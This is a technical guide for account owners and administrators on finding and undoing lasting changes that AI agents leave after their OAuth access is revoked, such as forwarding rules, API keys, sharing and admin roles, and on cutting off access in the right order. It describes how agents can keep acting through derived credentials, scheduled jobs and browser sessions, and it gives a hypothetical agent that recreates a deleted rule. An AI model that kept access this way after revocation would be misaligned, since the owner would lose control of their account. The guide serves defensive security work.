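# Account changes by AI agents that survive OAuth revocation: finding them, undoing them and judging the work done

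## What revoking an agent's access stops and what it leaves in place

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to decide what to do and then acts through other services, for example by filing mail, moving documents, editing a calendar or changing settings in an administrator console. To work in someone's account, it needs that person's permission, which is usually given through OAuth 2.0, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2012. The account owner can later withdraw this permission, which stops the agent's future requests but does not reverse earlier ones, some of which continue to have effects. For example, a forwarding rule the agent created will still forward mail, and a password it set will still open the account. A lasting change is an effect that persists after the agent's permission has been withdrawn.

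### How an agent gets into an account

Before OAuth, an outside program needed a person's password to get at their data. According to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the program had to store the password, typically in clear text, and gained far more access than its task required. The owner could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth gives each program its own credentials, so the owner can cancel one program's access without affecting the others.

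Suppose a mailbox owner connects a mail assistant. The assistant sends the owner's browser to the provider's authorization server, which asks for consent and issues credentials. The request lists the permissions the assistant wants, called scopes, such as reading mail or changing mail settings. The owner signs in and agrees, and the provider stores a record of the consent, called the grant. (Hardt uses "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the credential that an application exchanges for its first token.) The browser then returns to the assistant with a one-time code, which Hardt recommends should expire within ten minutes, and the assistant exchanges the code for an access token.

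The agent presents a short-lived access token with every request. The token grants particular scopes for a limited time, 3,600 seconds in Hardt's example, and Google notes that a single access token can cover several of its services. Many providers also issue a longer-lasting refresh token, which the agent uses only to get a new access token from the authorization server when the old one expires. The owner need not be present when the agent uses either token. Applications can call Google's services while running in the background, according to Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps*.

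A grant can remain in place after its tokens expire. At Google, a refresh token expires after six months without use, but the app's entry stays in the account. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, someone can therefore open a forgotten app two years later and it will work without a new consent screen.

### What happens when the owner presses "remove access"

Each provider designs its own button for revoking access. The guide *Listing Authorizations* points out that the OAuth 2.0 specification doesn't require providers to let users revoke access or suggest how they might do so.

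To remove an app's access at Google, the owner opens the account's linked apps page, selects "Access to your Google Account", picks the app, opens "See details", and then chooses "Remove access" and "Confirm". These steps come from Google's undated help page as it stood on 26 July 2026, which states that the app can then no longer access the account. The page also lists two other kinds of link that are easy to confuse with this one. "Stop using Sign in with Google" ends automatic sign-in to the app, and deleting a "Linked account" removes Google's access to the owner's account at the app. Neither removes the agent's grant.

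Once the owner confirms, the authorization server treats the grant as invalid, and the agent can no longer use its refresh token to get a new access token. Its current access token stops working at once or at expiry, depending on the provider's system. In *Revoke an AI Agent's Email Access*, a guide from the email-software company Nylas, Keshari writes that the agent's next call then fails with a 401 "Unauthorized" error. Keshari calls revoking the grant "the complete and final off switch for that one connection", but the same agent may have another connection. Keshari also warns about a Nylas command that deletes the grant from the local configuration but leaves it valid on the server. Disconnecting an agent from inside its own menus may do no more than that, so the provider's list is the place to check.

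### What the revocation standard covers

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) is a separate standard, written for revocation by the application rather than by the account owner. When a user logs out of an app or uninstalls it, the app can notify the authorization server that it no longer needs a token. The server confirms that the token belongs to that app and then invalidates it.

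Which tokens become invalid depends on which token the app names and on what the server supports. Every server that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. If the app names a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate all access tokens based on the same grant. If the app names an access token, the server may also revoke the refresh token. The server's policy determines whether the grant itself is revoked. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe the invalidation as immediate but allow for a delay while the change reaches all of a provider's servers. The server sends the same success reply if the token was already invalid, so the reply confirms only that the named token is invalid.

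RFC 7009 covers tokens, grants and the data a server keeps with them, such as session data. It does not cover anything the application did while its tokens worked, so a server can comply fully without changing any setting, file or key in the account. Lodderstedt and colleagues add that the standard does not generally aim to counter token theft and abuse.

This limit makes sense because rolling back everything an application had done would destroy wanted work along with unwanted. An authorization server records who may make requests, but not which results the owner wanted. Google gives the example of an event planner app that creates events in a user's calendar. Someone who stops using the app presumably still means to attend the events.

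### Three results that do not come together

Revoking an agent's access does much to stop it from acting on the account. It doesn't undo the changes the agent has already made or make the information it accessed private again.

Revoking a token may not completely end the agent's power to act. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list what can survive revocation. The list includes work that a service has already accepted and derived credentials, which are passwords, keys, tokens or grants that the agent created by using an earlier credential. In their example, an agent places a message in a remote queue. Its operator then receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and watches the local process exit, but the queued message still takes effect. In a small test suite that involved no real provider, Zhu and Wang found that retiring the agent's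 authority at its source did not stop an action that was already scheduled. The action failed only when the service due to carry it out had a barrier of its own. The tests show that this can happen in principle, but they don't measure how often it happens at commercial mail or file services.

Revoking an agent's access may also fail to stop other agents it has handed tasks to. Some token designs let the holder make a narrower token for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, finds no clear and immediate way to pass a revocation down a chain of such tokens.

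An application with permission to manage data can edit, create and delete it, and Google's steps for removing access do not reverse those changes. The owner has to repair the account separately, either by restoring its earlier state exactly or, where that is not possible, by offsetting the damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) argue more generally in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to use a tool does not establish whether a mistake made with it can be undone.

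An account owner cannot take back information that has reached someone outside the account, and restoring a backup does not undo the disclosure. Google tells users that a revoked app can get no more of their data, but that they may need to ask the developer to delete what it already holds. The owner cannot tell from inside the account whether the developer complied.

### Five kinds of lasting change

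Lasting changes in a mailbox, file store or administrator console fall into five kinds, according to where the effect sits.

| Kind | Example | Why it outlasts the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Mail settings | A rule that forwards incoming invoices to an outside address | The mail server applies the rule to each new message without consulting the agent's token |
| Credentials | An API key, a secret string that a program presents in place of a password | The service checks the key, not the grant under which the agent made it |
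| File sharing | A folder open to anyone who has its link | The permission belongs to the folder |
| Administrator settings | An ordinary user's account with a new administrator role | The role belongs to that user's account |
| Outside copies | A contact list on the agent developer's servers | The account's provider does not control those servers |

A provider could cancel some of these together with the grant. RFC 7009 neither forbids nor calls for this, so the owner has to check whether the provider does it.

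Credentials need particular care because they can let the agent, or anyone else who holds them, back in. A leftover API key is both a lasting change and a sign that the agent's access has not ended. An administrator role can also let the agent back in if the agent controls the account that received it.

One action can also leave two kinds of change. The forwarding rule is a mail setting, and each message it has forwarded is a copy outside the account. Deleting the rule stops further forwarding but doesn't retrieve the copies already sent.

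### Agents that use a signed-in browser

The discussion so far applies to agents that call an API, the interface a service offers to programs, and present a token with each request. Other agents operate a web browser as a person would, by clicking and typing. If the owner has signed in, the browser holds a session cookie, a piece of data that it sends with each request to identify the account. The agent's requests carry the same cookie, so they look like the owner's to the site.

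Scopes do not limit such an agent, because they attach to tokens. It can open any page the owner could open, including security pages for creating passwords or approving other applications, unless the site asks for the password again. Using OpenAI's Operator as an example, South writes that these agents bypass all the traditional authorization controls on APIs, and that telling their actions from the user's is nearly impossible. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, agent platforms would sign their web requests. The signatures would help a site recognise an agent, but would not by themselves restrict which pages it could reach.

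Revoking a grant does not end a browser session. Hardt places sign-in, including passwords and session cookies, outside the OAuth specification, and a revocation request under RFC 7009 identifies a token rather than a session cookie. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019), an article about Google's cloud platform, explains that the browser session is used only to start the authorization, so signing out afterward does not affect the refresh token. An owner whose agent had both a token and a browser therefore has to revoke the token and end the browser session separately.

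An agent that only used the browser may have no grant, so it would not appear in the list of linked apps. According to the same article, the consent step uses an existing Google session if there is one. An agent left in control of a signed-in browser may therefore be able to approve a new grant after the owner has removed the old one.

### Ending a session and removing an identity

In an organisation, the agent may also have its own identity in the company's directory, with an owner, group memberships and rights in several systems. South distinguishes revocation, which ends the agent's active session by cancelling its current credentials, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the identity and all its entitlements. South distinguishes them because an agent that has lost only its credentials may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, which South calls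 a dormant but persistent threat.

In South's account, a company starts de-provisioning an agent at its central identity provider, the system that confirms the identity of users and agents for all the others. An administrator deletes the agent's identity there, which also invalidates its credentials. The identity provider then signals the deletion to every connected system, those systems remove the agent from their access lists, and someone transfers or shuts down any resources it owned. This is more a recommendation than a description of current practice, since the directory format for agents that it relies on was still an experimental draft in 2025. For consumers, South describes a much simpler process in which the user deletes a custom agent or withdraws its permissions.

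Keshari makes a similar distinction, for a single mailbox, between revoking a grant and deleting the agent's own account. Revoking a grant leaves the user's mailbox intact, and the user can reconnect the agent in under a minute, while deleting the agent's account permanently destroys that account's mailbox. Confusing the two either leaves access active or destroys mail that somebody wanted.

De-provisioning covers more than revocation, but only what the systems have recorded under the agent's identity. South observes that services often log an agent's API calls as if the user had made them. A forwarding rule that the agent set up while acting as the user appears in the mailbox as the user's own, so deleting the agent from the directory does not stop it.

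## Working out what the agent could change and what it did change

After revoking an agent's grant, the owner needs to find the lasting changes the agent made. The owner first reads the scopes in the grant and lists every lasting change they allowed, then looks for each one in the provider's logs and the account's current settings. The list has to come first because logs expire and sometimes miss events. An owner who started from the logs would not consider a change missing from them, but a change on the list remains an open question even if the logs have no record of it.

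### Reading the permissions in the grant

Google shows an app's permissions on the same linked apps page where the owner removes it. For Microsoft 365, Push Security's *What to do if you find a malicious mail rule* explains how an administrator can find them. The administrator selects the user in the company directory, Azure Active Directory (now Entra ID), opens the list of applications and copies the agent's application ID. Searching for that ID under "Enterprise Applications" brings up the agent's entry, where "Permissions" lists what the agent may do. The guide's last step is deleting the application, so the administrator should copy the list first.

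An owner who removed the grant without noting its scopes may be able to reconstruct them from the vendor's documentation. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, for example, lists the permissions of a connector that searches a user's Outlook mail and creates drafts. One is Mail.ReadWrite, so an agent using the connector could have copied, altered or deleted messages. Its permission for settings is MailboxSettings.Read, which isn't enough to create a forwarding rule. The connector also asks every user for access to shared mailboxes, although it uses that access only when a particular option is on. The owner should therefore list everything the permissions allowed, including features nobody used.

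The same permission can cover one mailbox or every mailbox in a company, depending on how the agent was connected. In Microsoft's system, an app uses delegated permissions to act for a signed-in user and application permissions to act without one. Under a delegated permission, the user's own rights also limit the app, so an agent working for an employee can't open files that the employee can't open. Mail.Read covers every mailbox in the organisation when granted as an application permission, unless an administrator has restricted the app to particular ones. Google Workspace's nearest equivalent is domain-wide delegation, which lets a service account (an identity for a program rather than a person) act for any user in an organisation.

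The table lists the permissions that matter most for lasting changes. The Gmail entries follow Google's list of scopes and the Microsoft entries follow Microsoft's permissions reference, both as of June 2026. The limits for Directory.ReadWrite.All come from Automation Anywhere, an automation software vendor.

| Area | Permission | Lasting changes it allows | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reading, Google | `gmail.readonly` | Outside copies of messages and settings | Change, send or delete mail |
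| | `gmail.metadata` | Outside copies of labels and headers | Read message bodies |
| Mail reading, Microsoft | `Mail.Read` | Outside copies of messages | Change, send or delete mail |
| | `Mail.ReadBasic` | Outside copies of basic details, such as sender and subject | Read bodies, previews or attachments |
| Mail changes, Google | `gmail.modify` | Outside copies, sent messages, relabelled or trashed messages | Delete messages permanently at once; create filters |
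| | `mail.google.com` | The same, plus immediate permanent deletion | Create filters |
| Mail changes, Microsoft | `Mail.ReadWrite` | Outside copies; new, altered or deleted messages | Send mail |
| | `Mail.Send` | Sent messages | Read the mailbox |
| Mail settings, Google | `gmail.settings.basic` | Filters, a changed reply address, other settings | Add a forwarding address; switch on forwarding of all mail |
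| | `gmail.settings.sharing` | Forwarding addresses, forwarding of all mail, other people's access to the mailbox | Work without domain-wide delegation |
| Mail settings, Microsoft | `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` | Inbox rules, including forwarding rules; other settings | Send mail directly |
| Files, Google | `drive.readonly` | Outside copies of files | Change or share files |
| | `drive` | New, altered or deleted files; new sharing | Reach files closed to the user |
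| Files, Microsoft | `Files.Read` | Outside copies of files | Change or share files |
| | `Files.ReadWrite` | New, altered or deleted files; new sharing | Reach other people's files in a work account |
| Directory, Google | `admin.directory.user` | New, altered or deleted user accounts; new administrators | Open users' mail or files directly |
| Directory, Microsoft | `Directory.ReadWrite.All` | Altered users and groups | Delete users or groups; reset passwords |
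| | `Application.ReadWrite.All` | New applications; new credentials for existing ones | Manage consent grants |
| | `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All` | New privileges for itself, other applications or users | Take effect without an administrator's consent |

An app with read-only permission can still copy data, because the API sends it the contents of whatever it opens and it can store them. An agent with only `gmail.readonly` or `Files.Read` could hold a copy of everything that permission let it open, and the account would look the same as before. Mailboxes also receive password-reset links and sign-in codes from other services, so the owner should add their accounts on those services to the list.

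Scope names can mislead. `mail.google.com` sounds like it gives control of the whole mailbox, and it does allow permanent deletion, but creating a filter requires `gmail.settings.basic`. Google's sensitivity ratings don't help much either, because they determine how closely Google reviews an app. Google rates `gmail.send` as "sensitive", although no one can recall a message once it has reached an outside recipient, and `gmail.readonly` as "restricted", its strictest category. It also rates both `drive` and `drive.readonly` as restricted, though only `drive` allows changes.

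In Microsoft's directory, some permissions let an agent gain power beyond its own grant. Microsoft warns that an app with `Application.ReadWrite.All` can act as other entities and use their privileges, because it can manage their credentials. An app with `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All` can grant more privileges to itself, other applications or any user. If the agent had either permission, the administrator needs to find every application whose credentials or privileges the agent changed and check that application's permissions too. The search is narrower if the agent had only `Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy`, which lets it change only applications it owns.

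The `EWS.AccessAsUser.All` permission deserves more attention than `offline_access`. It gives an app the same mailbox access as the signed-in user through Exchange Web Services, an older interface to Microsoft's mail system, and by default the user can approve it without an administrator. `offline_access` lets an app keep using its access while the user is away, but Microsoft notes that it adds no other permissions.

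### Forwarding in Gmail and in Outlook

Whether the agent could have made a forwarding rule depends on the mail system, and Gmail and Outlook differ sharply.

Gmail forwards only to addresses that the account has registered and, where necessary, verified. To verify an address, Gmail sends it a message, and its owner must complete the process before forwarding can begin. An application can register an address through the API only if it uses a service account with domain-wide delegation. According to Google's reference page as of October 2026, the same restriction applies to auto-forwarding, which forwards all incoming mail.

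An agent with an ordinary grant can still create filters, which act on incoming messages that match chosen conditions. Google's reference page of May 2026 lists `gmail.settings.basic` as the only scope needed and gives a limit of 1,000 filters. According to Google's *Manage Gmail filters* (August 2026 version), a filter can forward matching messages to a verified address, archive them, mark them as read, send them to the trash or keep them out of spam.

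What an agent could do with a filter therefore depends on what the owner set up earlier. If the owner had once verified an old work address for forwarding, an agent with `gmail.settings.basic` could create a filter that forwards every message with an attachment to that address. Without a verified address, the agent couldn't forward mail this way, but it could still create a filter that moves a bank's messages to the trash. Agents have ready-made tools for creating Gmail filters. Glama's *create_filter* describes one that includes forwarding among its actions.

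The reply-to address also needs checking. According to Google's reference page, last updated in July 2025, an application without domain-wide delegation can update the sending settings of the account's primary address but not those of its other addresses. These settings include an optional reply-to address, according to a copy of Google's software documentation hosted by Debian. If the agent changed it, replies to the owner's mail may go to someone else, even if the account has no forwarding rule.

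In Outlook, an app needs only the `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` permission to create a forwarding rule, in both work and personal accounts. By default, a user can approve this permission without an administrator. Microsoft says the permission doesn't include sending mail. The app can't send mail with it directly, but Outlook carries out the rules that the app creates. Microsoft's own example creates a rule that forwards messages from a particular sender to another address. The reference page for creating rules mentions no verification of the recipient.

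Organisations can block automatic forwarding to outside addresses, so an Outlook forwarding rule may exist without any mail leaving. The owner should still treat the rule as a lasting change, because it could start forwarding mail if an administrator later relaxed the policy.

The difference also helps show who made a change. An agent with an ordinary API grant could not have added an unfamiliar forwarding address in Gmail, so the owner should look for a service account with domain-wide delegation, an agent that controlled a signed-in browser, or a person with access to the account. An unfamiliar forwarding rule in Outlook could have come from any of these or from an app with `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite`.

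### Searching the logs

Detailed audit logs are mainly available for business accounts. The owner of a personal account has much less to search and must rely on the current settings. In an organisation, an administrator can search the logs below.

| Log | What it can show | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Google OAuth token log | Apps' access to users' accounts | 6 months |
| Google Gmail log | Events affecting messages | 6 months |
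| Google email log search | Delivery of particular messages | 30 days |
| Google Drive log | File activity, including sharing | 6 months |
| Google Admin log | Changes in the administrator console | 6 months |
| Google Takeout log | Bulk exports of account data | 6 months |
| Microsoft Entra sign-in and audit logs | Sign-ins and directory changes | 7 days on the free edition, 30 days on P1 or P2 |
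| Microsoft Purview Audit (Standard) | Mail, file and directory activity | 180 days |
| Microsoft Purview Audit (Premium) | The same | 1 year for Exchange, OneDrive, SharePoint and Entra; 180 days for other activity; up to 10 years with an add-on |

Google's retention periods come from its *Data retention and lag times*, as of July 2026, which gives the same periods for every edition. The periods for Premium come from Microsoft, as of May 2026. The much shorter periods for Entra's own logs come from Redress Compliance, a software-licensing consultancy. An administrator should export the Entra logs first, because the details of a sign-in may disappear months before the record of what happened after it.

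Records may go back further for one user than for another in the same company, because Microsoft ties the longer Premium retention to the licence of the user who generated the record. If an agent worked in a manager's mailbox and an assistant's, a search may reach back a year for the manager but only 180 days for the assistant. Older guides may give the Standard period as 90 days, because Microsoft began to extend it only in October 2023.

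The administrator can use the list of possible changes to decide which logs to check. For Google accounts, new sharing appears in the Drive log and new administrator roles appear in the Admin log. For Microsoft accounts, Texas A&M University's guide to the audit log lists file views, downloads, shares and permission changes under SharePoint and OneDrive. Sent mail and mailbox access are under Exchange, and sign-ins, password changes and group changes are under Entra.

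The best place to start looking for mail rules is the mailbox's current settings, because they show a rule however old it is. Microsoft's instructions for compromised accounts include a search for hidden inbox rules. But the settings may not show who created a rule. The stored rule in Microsoft's example includes a name, position in the sequence, conditions and actions, but no author or creation date, so the administrator needs a log entry for those.

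Microsoft advises administrators to begin the search's date range just before the suspicious activity and not to filter for particular activities at first. For an agent, the natural starting date is the day it received its grant. Administrators can then run narrower searches for each change the grant permitted.

A search run immediately after revocation may miss recent events. Google's Gmail, Drive and Admin logs usually update within a couple of minutes, but the token log takes a couple of hours. The entry that marks the end of a Takeout export can take many days to appear. Google warns that some events may arrive even later and that, in rare cases, an event may never appear. An administrator should repeat the search after a few days, especially if the agent was active shortly before it lost access.

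What an agent read is harder to trace than what it changed. The events an organisation can find in Microsoft's audit log have depended on its edition, although Texas A&M University describes the log as capturing every user action. *Microsoft Purview Audit*, an article by the consultancy Gravity Union, lists events that were exclusive to Premium until they became available in Standard in 2023, including MailItemsAccessed, which records access to messages, and the event for mailbox searches. According to TheNote's *Updates to Gmail log events*, a summary of a Google announcement, Google introduced a Gmail event called "message content accessed" specifically for Gemini, its own AI system. An administrator therefore can't count on it to show what another company's agent read.

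Google Workspace administrators cannot delete log events or change how long Google keeps them, so an agent with administrator rights could not have erased its traces from those logs. Organisations can send their Workspace audit logs to Google Cloud and keep them there for longer. Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace*, as it stood in August 2026, notes that new events stop arriving once someone turns this sharing off. A gap in the Google Cloud copy is therefore worth investigating, and the original Workspace logs may fill it if they haven't expired.

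An empty search result is evidence only about the period and events that the log covers. If an agent had access to a Google Workspace account for nine months and the Drive log covers only the last six, the log cannot show whether the agent shared a folder in the first three. The administrator can check the current sharing settings, but these would reveal only a folder that is still shared, not one that was shared and later closed. For each possible change, the administrator should record whether it is present now, whether a log shows that it happened, and whether the logs go back far enough to show whether it happened.

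### Telling the agent's changes from the owner's

Services often log an agent's calls under the user's name, as South observed, so the administrator should open each entry's details and look for signs of which program made the request.

The clearest sign that the agent made a change is a log entry with an application or client ID that matches the agent's, which shows that the request came through the agent's connection rather than, say, the owner's phone. If the entry has no such ID, the administrator can compare the time of the change with the dates of the connected apps. In its guide, Push Security looks for an unexpected application dated close to the creation of a mail rule, then checks whether its permissions include `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite`. A match makes the app a plausible source but does not prove that it created the rule.

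Sessions and network addresses can help show whether the agent or the owner made a change. Microsoft's sign-in log includes the address, location and time of each sign-in. An agent that runs on its vendor's servers normally connects from a different address than the owner's home or office, and the vendor may be able to supply the addresses the agent uses. This comparison fails for an agent that worked in the owner's browser, because it shared the owner's address and session.

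Timing helps identify who made a change when the owner could not have made it. A rule created while the owner was on a flight without internet access is unlikely to be theirs, and twenty folders shared within a few seconds suggest a program. A change made after the agent finished its task may still be the agent's if the agent scheduled it earlier.

The agent vendor's run log, if one exists, may contain the owner's instructions and each action the agent attempted. Unlike a client ID, it can show whether the owner asked for the change. The administrator should match its entries against the provider's log. If a new filter appears only in the run log, the provider's log is probably incomplete. If a change appears only in the provider's log, someone else may have made it or the run log may be incomplete. Because the vendor controls the run log, the log is better evidence of what the agent did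 than of what it did not do.

Providers may keep better records of agents that run on their own platforms. In April 2026, Google's *Run a search in the audit and investigation tool* described the log for Workspace Studio, Google's tool for building automated workflows, as covering both user and agent activity. It mentioned only user activity when describing the Takeout and Vault logs.

If the owner didn't make a change, an intruder could have made it rather than the agent. Push Security's guide lists guessed passwords, phishing and malware among the possible causes of an unexplained mail rule. If the sign-in log shows many failed logins followed by a successful one from an unfamiliar place, the administrator should check for an intruder as well as investigating the agent.

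When the evidence doesn't show who made a change, the owner should decide what to do based on the change's effect. If it sends out data or gives someone access, the owner should record its details and disable it at once, as Push Security recommends for a suspicious mail rule. The owner should then ask everyone who uses the account whether they need it and, if nobody claims it, treat it as the agent's and remove it. A filter that only adds a label can stay in place while the owner asks. The owner should be more careful with edited files, because undoing an edit could destroy a colleague's work. Any change of unknown origin should stay on the list, with a note of the logs searched and how far back they went.

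## Cutting off access in the right order

An agent can keep making changes while the owner searches for the ones it has already made. The owner therefore needs to close every way into the account before repairing anything, in this order:

1. Save whatever the next steps would destroy. Once the owner removes an app, its entry disappears from the list of connected apps, along with its scopes and the date of consent. Copying that entry, the list of app passwords and the agent's run log takes a few minutes. The provider's audit logs can wait unless they are about to expire.
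2. Stop the agent's running and scheduled work, using the agent's own controls. Revocation may not reach a job that another service has already accepted, like the queued message in Zhu and Wang's example. If the controls don't respond, the owner should move on rather than wait for the vendor.
3. Suspend the account, or revoke the agent's grant and end its sessions. The agent then can't get new tokens.
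4. Disable the derived credentials. An agent that still had its grant could replace a deleted key at once, so the grant has to go first.
5. Begin repairs.

The providers' checklists don't include saving records. Google's *Identify and secure compromised accounts*, as of June 2026, tells administrators to suspend the user first, then investigate, revoke access and finally return the account. Under Microsoft's checklist, the administrator disables the account and revokes its sessions, then checks sign-in devices, apps and administrator roles, and looks at mail forwarding last. Both checklists deal with hijacked accounts, where a few minutes can matter. If an agent is doing damage right now, the owner should also cut access first. Suspending a user doesn't delete their mail or files, so little evidence is lost.

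Deleting the agent's application puts evidence at greater risk than deactivating it. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* (June 2026 version) explains that a deleted application stays in a recycle bin for 30 days, while a deactivated one keeps its permissions and settings for investigators to examine.

### Why repairs come last

Suppose an agent has instructions to keep a bookkeeper supplied with invoices, and it holds a second credential that can change mail settings. The owner deletes the agent's forwarding rule at 10:20 and confirms a minute later that it is gone. At 10:30 the agent runs again on schedule, finds no rule and recreates it. The agent is only carrying out its task, so this can happen without malice. File repairs can go wrong in the same way, and the agent's new edits also get mixed into the restored version.

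*Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory M365 Compromise*, published in 2021 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also tells organisations to carry out its steps in the order given. It warns that incomplete work can leave an intruder in place, undetected, for a long time. In 2025 a CISA official said organisations had struggled for years with the correct sequence. The advice concerns skilled intruders who hide in whole networks. An owner dealing with one mail assistant can use a much shorter list, but a surviving credential defeats the repairs in either case.

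A forwarding rule that is still sending out mail is an exception. The owner should switch it off immediately and check it again once the agent's credentials are gone.

### What each switch ends and what it spares

Administrators can cut off access in several ways, and each leaves something running. The table draws on Google's and Microsoft's help pages, and the text gives the dates.

| Switch | What it ends | What it spares |
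|---|---|---|
| Removing one app, Google | That app's access to the user's data | Browser sessions, app passwords and other apps; the user can approve the app again |
| Resetting sign-in cookies, Google | The user's sessions on all devices and browsers | Grants to outside apps; possibly a session with an outside sign-in provider |
| Revoking sessions, Microsoft | Refresh tokens for every app, and sign-in cookies | Some unexpired access tokens; sessions that other applications manage themselves |
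| Changing the password, Google | Tokens that include a mail scope; app passwords | Apps Script tokens; tokens without a mail scope |
| Changing the password, Microsoft | Cookies and tokens that depend on the password | App passwords; often a hosted agent's refresh token |
| Suspending the user, Google | Sign-in, cookies and OAuth tokens; new mail and invitations | Other people's access to shared files; a chat already in progress |
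| Disabling the user, Microsoft | New sign-ins and new tokens | Some unexpired access tokens; sessions that other applications manage themselves |
| Blocking the app, Google | Users' ability to connect the app again | The user's browser sessions and app passwords |
| Blocking the app, Microsoft | New tokens for the app | Unexpired access tokens; credentials the app created elsewhere |

None of these switches is certain to disable an API key, which is why derived credentials need a step of their own.

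The way to cut off an agent's access depends on how it connected. Suspending one user does little to stop a service account with domain-wide delegation or an agent with Microsoft's application permissions, because neither depends on that user's account. In these cases, the administrator has to remove the delegation or block the application.

If the agent controlled a signed-in browser, the administrator should end that session before removing the grant, so that the agent can't approve a new one. According to Google's *Manage a user's security settings*, resetting the sign-in cookies can take up to an hour to end current Gmail sessions. If the organisation uses another company's single sign-on, Google says to end that single sign-on session first, because it may let the browser straight back in. The administrator should check the list of connected apps again after the hour has passed.

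The user can also let the agent back in by accident. In 2016, Google began revoking mail tokens after password changes. In *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, Winser and Chun (2016) told developers to detect a revoked token and prompt the user to authorise the app again. A well-built agent may therefore ask to reconnect after its token is revoked, and a busy employee may click "Allow". Google notes that removing an app doesn't stop the user from connecting it again. An administrator can prevent this by blocking the scopes the app needs and keeping a list of approved apps.

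Microsoft offers two reversible ways to block an application. Deactivating the application's original registration blocks it in every organisation that uses it. Disabling sign-in blocks it only in the administrator's own organisation, so this is the practical choice for an agent that an outside vendor registered. If the organisation registered the agent itself, Microsoft recommends removing the application's other owners before deactivating it, because any of them could reactivate it.

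### What a password change does

Many people change their password first when something goes wrong, but this doesn't always cut off an agent. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, as of March 2026, a password change revokes both access and refresh tokens, but only for applications that use mail scopes. One mail scope is enough for Google to revoke the whole token, according to Winser and Chun. An agent with Gmail and Drive scopes in one token therefore loses access to both, while an agent with only Drive access keeps working.

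Programs built on Apps Script, Google's platform for small programs that work with its services, keep their tokens even if they read mail. The 2016 announcement also exempted apps from Google's Marketplace. The current page lists only Apps Script, but an administrator should still remove a Marketplace agent by hand. Mail sessions an app has already opened over IMAP, an older mail protocol, can also continue until the access token expires, usually within an hour.

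Google's pages disagree about whether changing an account's password revokes its app passwords, which are 16-digit codes that let older apps into the account. The March 2026 copy of the token page says that a password change doesn't affect them. Google's *Reset a user's password*, as of June 2026, says that a reset revokes all of them, and Google's *Sign in with app passwords*, as of July 2026, says the same about a change made by the user. The older page is probably out of date, since the two newer pages agree and the older one says that any change will be announced. Google's checklist for compromised accounts still lists removing app passwords as a separate step, so the owner should delete them individually and not rely on the password change.

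As of May 2026, Microsoft warns that resetting the account password doesn't revoke app passwords, and that the user should delete them.

Refresh tokens are harder to predict, because Microsoft treats them differently depending on the type of application and who changes the password. An agent that runs on its vendor's servers is normally a "confidential client", an application that can keep its own credentials secret. According to a July 2025 Microsoft table, such a client's refresh token survives a password change by the user or a reset by an administrator in the Azure portal, but not an administrator's reset in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center. The token lasts 90 days by default, and the client receives a new one each time it uses it. An employee could therefore change their password and leave a hosted agent connected for months.

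Revoking all of the user's refresh tokens is more reliable, because it covers every type in the table. Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft added steps for this in June 2026. The administrator opens the user's page in the Entra admin center, clears "Account enabled" and then selects "Revoke sessions". Guests are an exception, because their home organisation has to revoke their tokens. Ordinary single sign-out isn't a substitute, because it revokes cookies but not refresh tokens.

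### How long an access token survives

Whether an access token stops working immediately after revocation depends on how the service checks it. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the German security company ERNW, distinguishes two designs. A reference token doesn't contain its permissions, so the service has to look them up on the authorization server, which also shows whether the token has been revoked. A self-contained token carries its permissions and expiry time under a digital signature. The service can check that signature without contacting the authorization server, so it may still accept the token after revocation.

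Suppose an agent receives a 60-minute access token at 10:00 and uses it to create an API key at 10:05. The owner revokes the grant at 10:10.

| Credential | If the service checks revocation on every request | If the service doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | Stops at 10:10 | Stops at 10:10 |
| Access token from 10:00 | Stops at 10:10 | Works until 11:00 |
| API key from 10:05 | Works until someone disables it or it expires | Works until someone disables it or it expires |

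The service's checks affect only the access token. Without them, the agent can create credentials for another 50 minutes. If the owner finds and disables the key at 10:30, the agent could make another at 10:45, so the owner needs to search again after 11:00. But the owner may not know when the agent last renewed its token, and a token issued at 10:09 would last until 11:09. The safe rule is to wait one full token lifetime after revocation before the second search, which here means 11:10. ERNW gives the usual lifetime at Microsoft as 60 to 90 minutes, and the upper figure would move the second search to 11:40.

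Microsoft has tried to close this gap with continuous access evaluation, through which its sign-in system tells services to stop accepting a user's tokens. As of December 2025, Microsoft lists five events that trigger it:

- an administrator deletes or disables the account
- someone changes or resets the password
- someone turns on multifactor authentication for the user
- an administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens
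- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk

Microsoft warns that the message can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, so in the example the access token might last until 10:25. When ERNW triggered the events and polled the services every ten seconds, SharePoint and Teams usually rejected the token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, the interface that many agents use, took from a few seconds to several minutes. ERNW measured each combination only three times, so these figures are rough.

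Few services take part, however. ERNW found support in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens it could inspect. The application also has to request the special token each time, so an agent that never does gets an ordinary token that may stay valid until it expires. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) shows how administrators can filter the sign-in log for the special tokens. They can use the same filter to check whether a particular agent used them.

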